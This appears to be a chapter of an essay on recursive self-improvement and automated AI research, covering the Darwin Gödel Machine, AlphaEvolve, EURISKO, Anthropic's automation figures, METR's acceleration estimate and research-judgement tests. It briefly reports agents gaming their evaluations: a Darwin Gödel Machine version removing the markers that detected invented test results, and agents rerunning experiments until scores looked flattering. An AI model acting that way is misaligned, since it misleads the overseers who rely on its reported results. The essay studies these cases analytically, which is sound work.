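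The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to Good's loop because the agent that solves programming problems also rewrites its own harness. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including some that score worse, since one of these may lead to a better design later. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The weights stayed fixed here too, and the researchers assumed that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. When they asked it to stop inventing the results of tests it hadn't run, one version scored well without solving the problem, as H59 had in EURISKO, by removing the markers that their software used to detect such inventions.

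AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does affect how the company produces its models. It uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, runs the changed versions and builds on the best. In 2025, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one of the kernels used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Gemini therefore helped to produce its successors, but the faster kernel does the same calculation as before, so it makes a new Gemini slightly cheaper to train without making it better at improving kernels.

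### When selection can replace understanding

Trial and selection needs enough attempts to find a change that works. In AIDE²'s main run, one proposal in 14 succeeded, and the loop took a little under two hours per proposal. If each trial were a three-month training run, 14 in a row would take three and a half years. Conditions were about as favourable as they get for AlphaEvolve, which could test its kernels quickly and check that they gave the right results.

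Understanding still helps because better proposals reduce the number of attempts needed. When EURISKO simulated the evolution of animals, Lenat saw hardly any progress with random mutations and rapid progress once heuristics guided them. In AIDE², many of the rejected proposals resembled well-known methods, such as evolving several separate populations of solutions that exchange members. Claude was evidently drawing on what people had written about search, and the tests then showed which proposals helped this particular agent. Both systems needed some understanding to make good guesses, but they didn't need to know in advance which guesses were right.

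Selection also needs a test that covers what people want from the system. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three kinds of self-modifying agent practise on each of six games, making 18 combinations. The agents improved on new examples of the same game at the same difficulty in 16 combinations, on harder examples in 14, and on a different game that called for the same main ability in only 9. All three agents got better at Sweepmine by practising on Hero, but practising on Sweepmine made them slightly worse at Hero. A developer who tested the agents only on the game they had practised would not have known this.

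Rare failures are harder to catch, as EURISKO's changes to its own code show. The Lisp instruction EQUAL checks whether two lists have the same contents, while the faster EQ checks whether they are the same list in the computer's memory. EURISKO found that EQ often gives the same result and began to replace EQUAL with it. This occasionally made the program faster, but most of these replacements were bugs. Suppose a program compares this week's shopping list with last week's. If this week's list is last week's under a new name, both instructions return true. If someone has typed the same items again, only EQUAL does. The change would pass a test that includes only the first case, but a programmer who knows what EQ compares can see the danger without running anything.

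Even a test with the right kind of cases may not have enough of them. If a change causes a failure once in every 1,000 uses, the chance that a test of 300 uses misses it is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

It would take about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Running that many is practical for a kernel, but not when each use is a long project or when the failure does serious harm.

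Some harm also appears only after many further changes, as it did with group B's compiler. A useless rule does version 85 very little harm today, but every later rewriter has to read it and work around it. The grade could reflect this harm if it included how well other agents manage to improve each version. But three runs of 50 steps for each of the 99 proposals would mean grading 14,850 agents instead of 99, and three such runs were too few to show whether version 47 or the human-engineered agent was the better improver.

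## Automated research inside AI companies, and what it implies for forecasts

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude is helping to build the models that will replace it, which is much closer to the loop that Good described than tests such as AI4AI-Bench, where agents worked on small models that nobody needed.

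### What it means for Claude to lead a task

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes ways to measure how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

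Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI does. That copy rated more than 90% of the work at the level of collaboration or higher, and none of it as fully autonomous.

So Claude was rating Claude's work, using records that may overstate its contribution. A log keeps every line of code an agent wrote, but not the lunch conversation in which two researchers decided what to try. A constant bias of this kind wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The cut-off between levels might explain some of the rise, because a modest improvement in a model can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

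Programs do some of the supervising, so a person doesn't read everything. One program checks agents' actions before they take effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for August, according to IT之家. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer.

Claude's share of the code is much higher than 26%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was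 somewhat lower, partly because the developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

None of these figures measures how fast the models are improving. A company could write eight times as much code without coming up with good ideas any faster.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

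The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Allowing for all this, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

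The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would be consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. This matters for forecasts because a single jump would give little evidence about next year's progress.

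Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on much of this, including its finding that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

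Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the report appeared, so it had a reason to look fast. But its earlier statement had been more modest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it granted that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

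### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI's help. METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, a finding that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

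Companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this reduces AI's share to less than half. Researchers who can test ideas faster need more chips to test them on, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to supply them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

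pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles the compute for experiments, the pace of research doubles. With the extra labour alone, the pace would rise by a factor of 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46, so less than half of the increase would come from AI.

The distinction between added AI labour and added compute matters for a forecast, even if one counts the whole increase as an effect of AI in a looser sense because the company bought the extra compute because of AI. A better model can add labour as soon as it is ready, but adding compute takes time because the chips have to be built and supplied with electricity.

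### What Claude is given, and what people decide

Anthropic's examples give some idea of the understanding this work requires. In one, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging option caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash on purpose and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

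Claude needed to understand the software well enough to think of possible causes, and it could test each one immediately. Just to stop the crashes, it did not need to know why anyone had added the option. Roeckx was in a much worse position with OpenSSL, because running the program would not have shown him what his change did.

A larger job in April 2026 depended more on fast reading. Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic's explanation is that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in their heads.

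Claude also does well when someone else has defined success. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small network. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading 52 as the speed-up of a real training run.

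In a more open-ended project, agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and shared their findings with each other. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

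In all of these cases, Claude worked from the code, logs, experimental results and other workers' notes that a human colleague would use. Access to its developer's systems and skill at understanding programs and interpreting experiments were enough. Claude did not need to report its own internal states or know what any of its weights did.

People still decided the direction of the research. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes a similar division across AI companies. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's list of what people still do better includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust, and recognising dead ends. Somebody has to check the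 results because agents can produce misleading ones, as they did in InnovationEval by rerunning experiments until they got flattering scores.

Delegation on this scale can leave people unsure of their own projects. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Tests of research judgement

Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude is getting better at these decisions. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave models the record up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

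Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of moment it is, so a researcher who always followed the model would avoid some bad steps but also abandon many good plans.

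*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests an earlier decision in the research process, which of two proposals is worth pursuing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses only scores that a researcher was strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart. Another human researcher would agree with the scores on an estimated 77% of the 92 pairs that remained.

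The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs of proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are excellent at engineering, did about as well as chance. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance may be luck. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it, and presumably too little to whether the experiment would work.

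The researchers agreed with each other much less before the discussions and filtering, at an estimated 53%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. Both the people and the model might do better with more effort.

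Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. Still, unlike the debugging and optimisation examples, it tests the ability to predict what can be learned from an experiment before running it, which is needed to choose between proposals. Such predictions matter most when an experiment takes a month and thousands of chips.

### The effect of speeding up part of the work

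By Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan also applied to AI research, making a share p of the work k times faster gives an overall speed-up of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Take p = 0.58, the share of working time that the developers in Xia and colleagues' study spent on comprehension, and suppose that AI makes this part ten times faster:

S = 1 / (0.42 + 0.058) ≈ 2.1

If AI made comprehension instantaneous, the second term would vanish:

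S = 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.4

Once AI makes comprehension ten times faster, making it infinitely fast adds little, because comprehension then takes only 12% of the shortened working time. The other 88% is work that AI has not sped up. These numbers are only illustrative, since the developers were not AI researchers, who also spend time waiting for training runs.

The share of work that AI doesn't speed up can also shrink, which raises S much more than a further increase in k. Suppose that AI learns to do three quarters of the remaining work ten times faster too. Then p rises to 0.895, and S to about 5.1. Code review at Anthropic may be becoming part of the work that AI speeds up. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has an automated reviewer read the proposed changes. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind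 past incidents on its website claude.ai. People can also reorganise their work around the tasks that AI has made faster, for example by running five experiments instead of holding a meeting about which one to run.

The share of work that automation leaves untouched can also grow. Eight times as much code requires more review, and Anthropic's staff now have more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

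### From faster researchers to a forecast

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to how much faster the researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to do so about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
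2. Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, a pace two to three times as fast therefore needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

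Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. Other estimates of how much labour must accelerate to double progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a factor of five and attributes an estimate of about eight to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had earlier estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or a factor of about 40.

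The forecast depends largely on the choice of formula. In Cotra's formula, a hundred times as much labour makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, even with no more chips. Under Amdahl's law, if half of the process consists of waiting for experiments, no amount of labour can more than double its speed.

From this starting point, Cotra describes how software could drive a rapid acceleration, as better models help researchers build still better models faster. If this keeps compounding, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures to predict that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's trend starts in February,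 at less than 1%, so it covers very little time, and no task has yet reached the scale's final level.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the report persuaded him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. Forecasts tend to combine these two conclusions. Better models have evidently added a lot of research labour, but a twofold speed-up shows only that a shortage of compute for experiments has not stopped progress yet. The shortage might still do so at three or five times the old pace, and some better algorithms may work, or be discoverable, only with larger training runs.

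### Whether understanding will be the limit

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. The experts disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, warns that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because each view rests on different assumptions about how AI research works. Responses to METR's estimate have since roughly fit this warning. Few of the people who responded dispute that something sped up, but they draw very different conclusions.

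Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI systems lack the judgement self-improvement would require. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks whose answers software can check, and developers train models on such tasks, so progress on them doesn't show that models are getting better at deciding what to investigate. Salvaggio cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents did the engineering for a research paper but could not judge when to start again. He also questions the "self" in self-improvement, since agents depend on scores and tests that somebody else has to supply. Many copies of one model are likely to produce similar ideas, and he compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

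The comparison fits a model that learns only from its own opinions better than it fits Anthropic's research, where experiments add information that no model produced, such as whether code runs faster. Salvaggio's doubt about benchmarks has more support. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the institute's work. None met its standard for employees, although two of them lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic based its own index.

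Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view and gives judgement a smaller role. Ideas like the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart. Its essay argues that most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The speed of this cycle depends mostly on tools and resources. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each person could direct far more work than before.

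The history of the field gives this view some support, and EURISKO and AIDE² showed that selection can improve a program without anyone knowing why a change works. But selection requires repeated trials. If experiments drive progress, the supply of chips limits it, and better judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable as each one requires more computing power. Anthropic acknowledges that chips or energy could turn out to be the real constraint, though it doesn't expect progress to stall.

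AI might also help developers understand how models work by speeding up interpretability research. Language models already write the descriptions of features on Neuronpedia, and agents could take over much of the sorting that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. An agent can test some of this work by predicting what Claude will answer when a group of features is reversed, then reversing them and checking the answer. Developers could use such results to decide which training data to change, and so avoid failed training runs.

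Other parts of interpretability are as hard to score as a research proposal. Baig and colleagues give the example of finding out whether a model is being deceptive, which requires working out what it believes and intends. A study cited by Barez and colleagues found that access to a model's activations doesn't always help. Anthropic responds that judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% on researchers' detours fits this view, but the *TASTE* results give it little support so far.

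The order in which these abilities improve affects safety as well as speed. AISI warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. A company can keep a change because it raised a score, and use it to train the next model, before anyone has explained what the change did.
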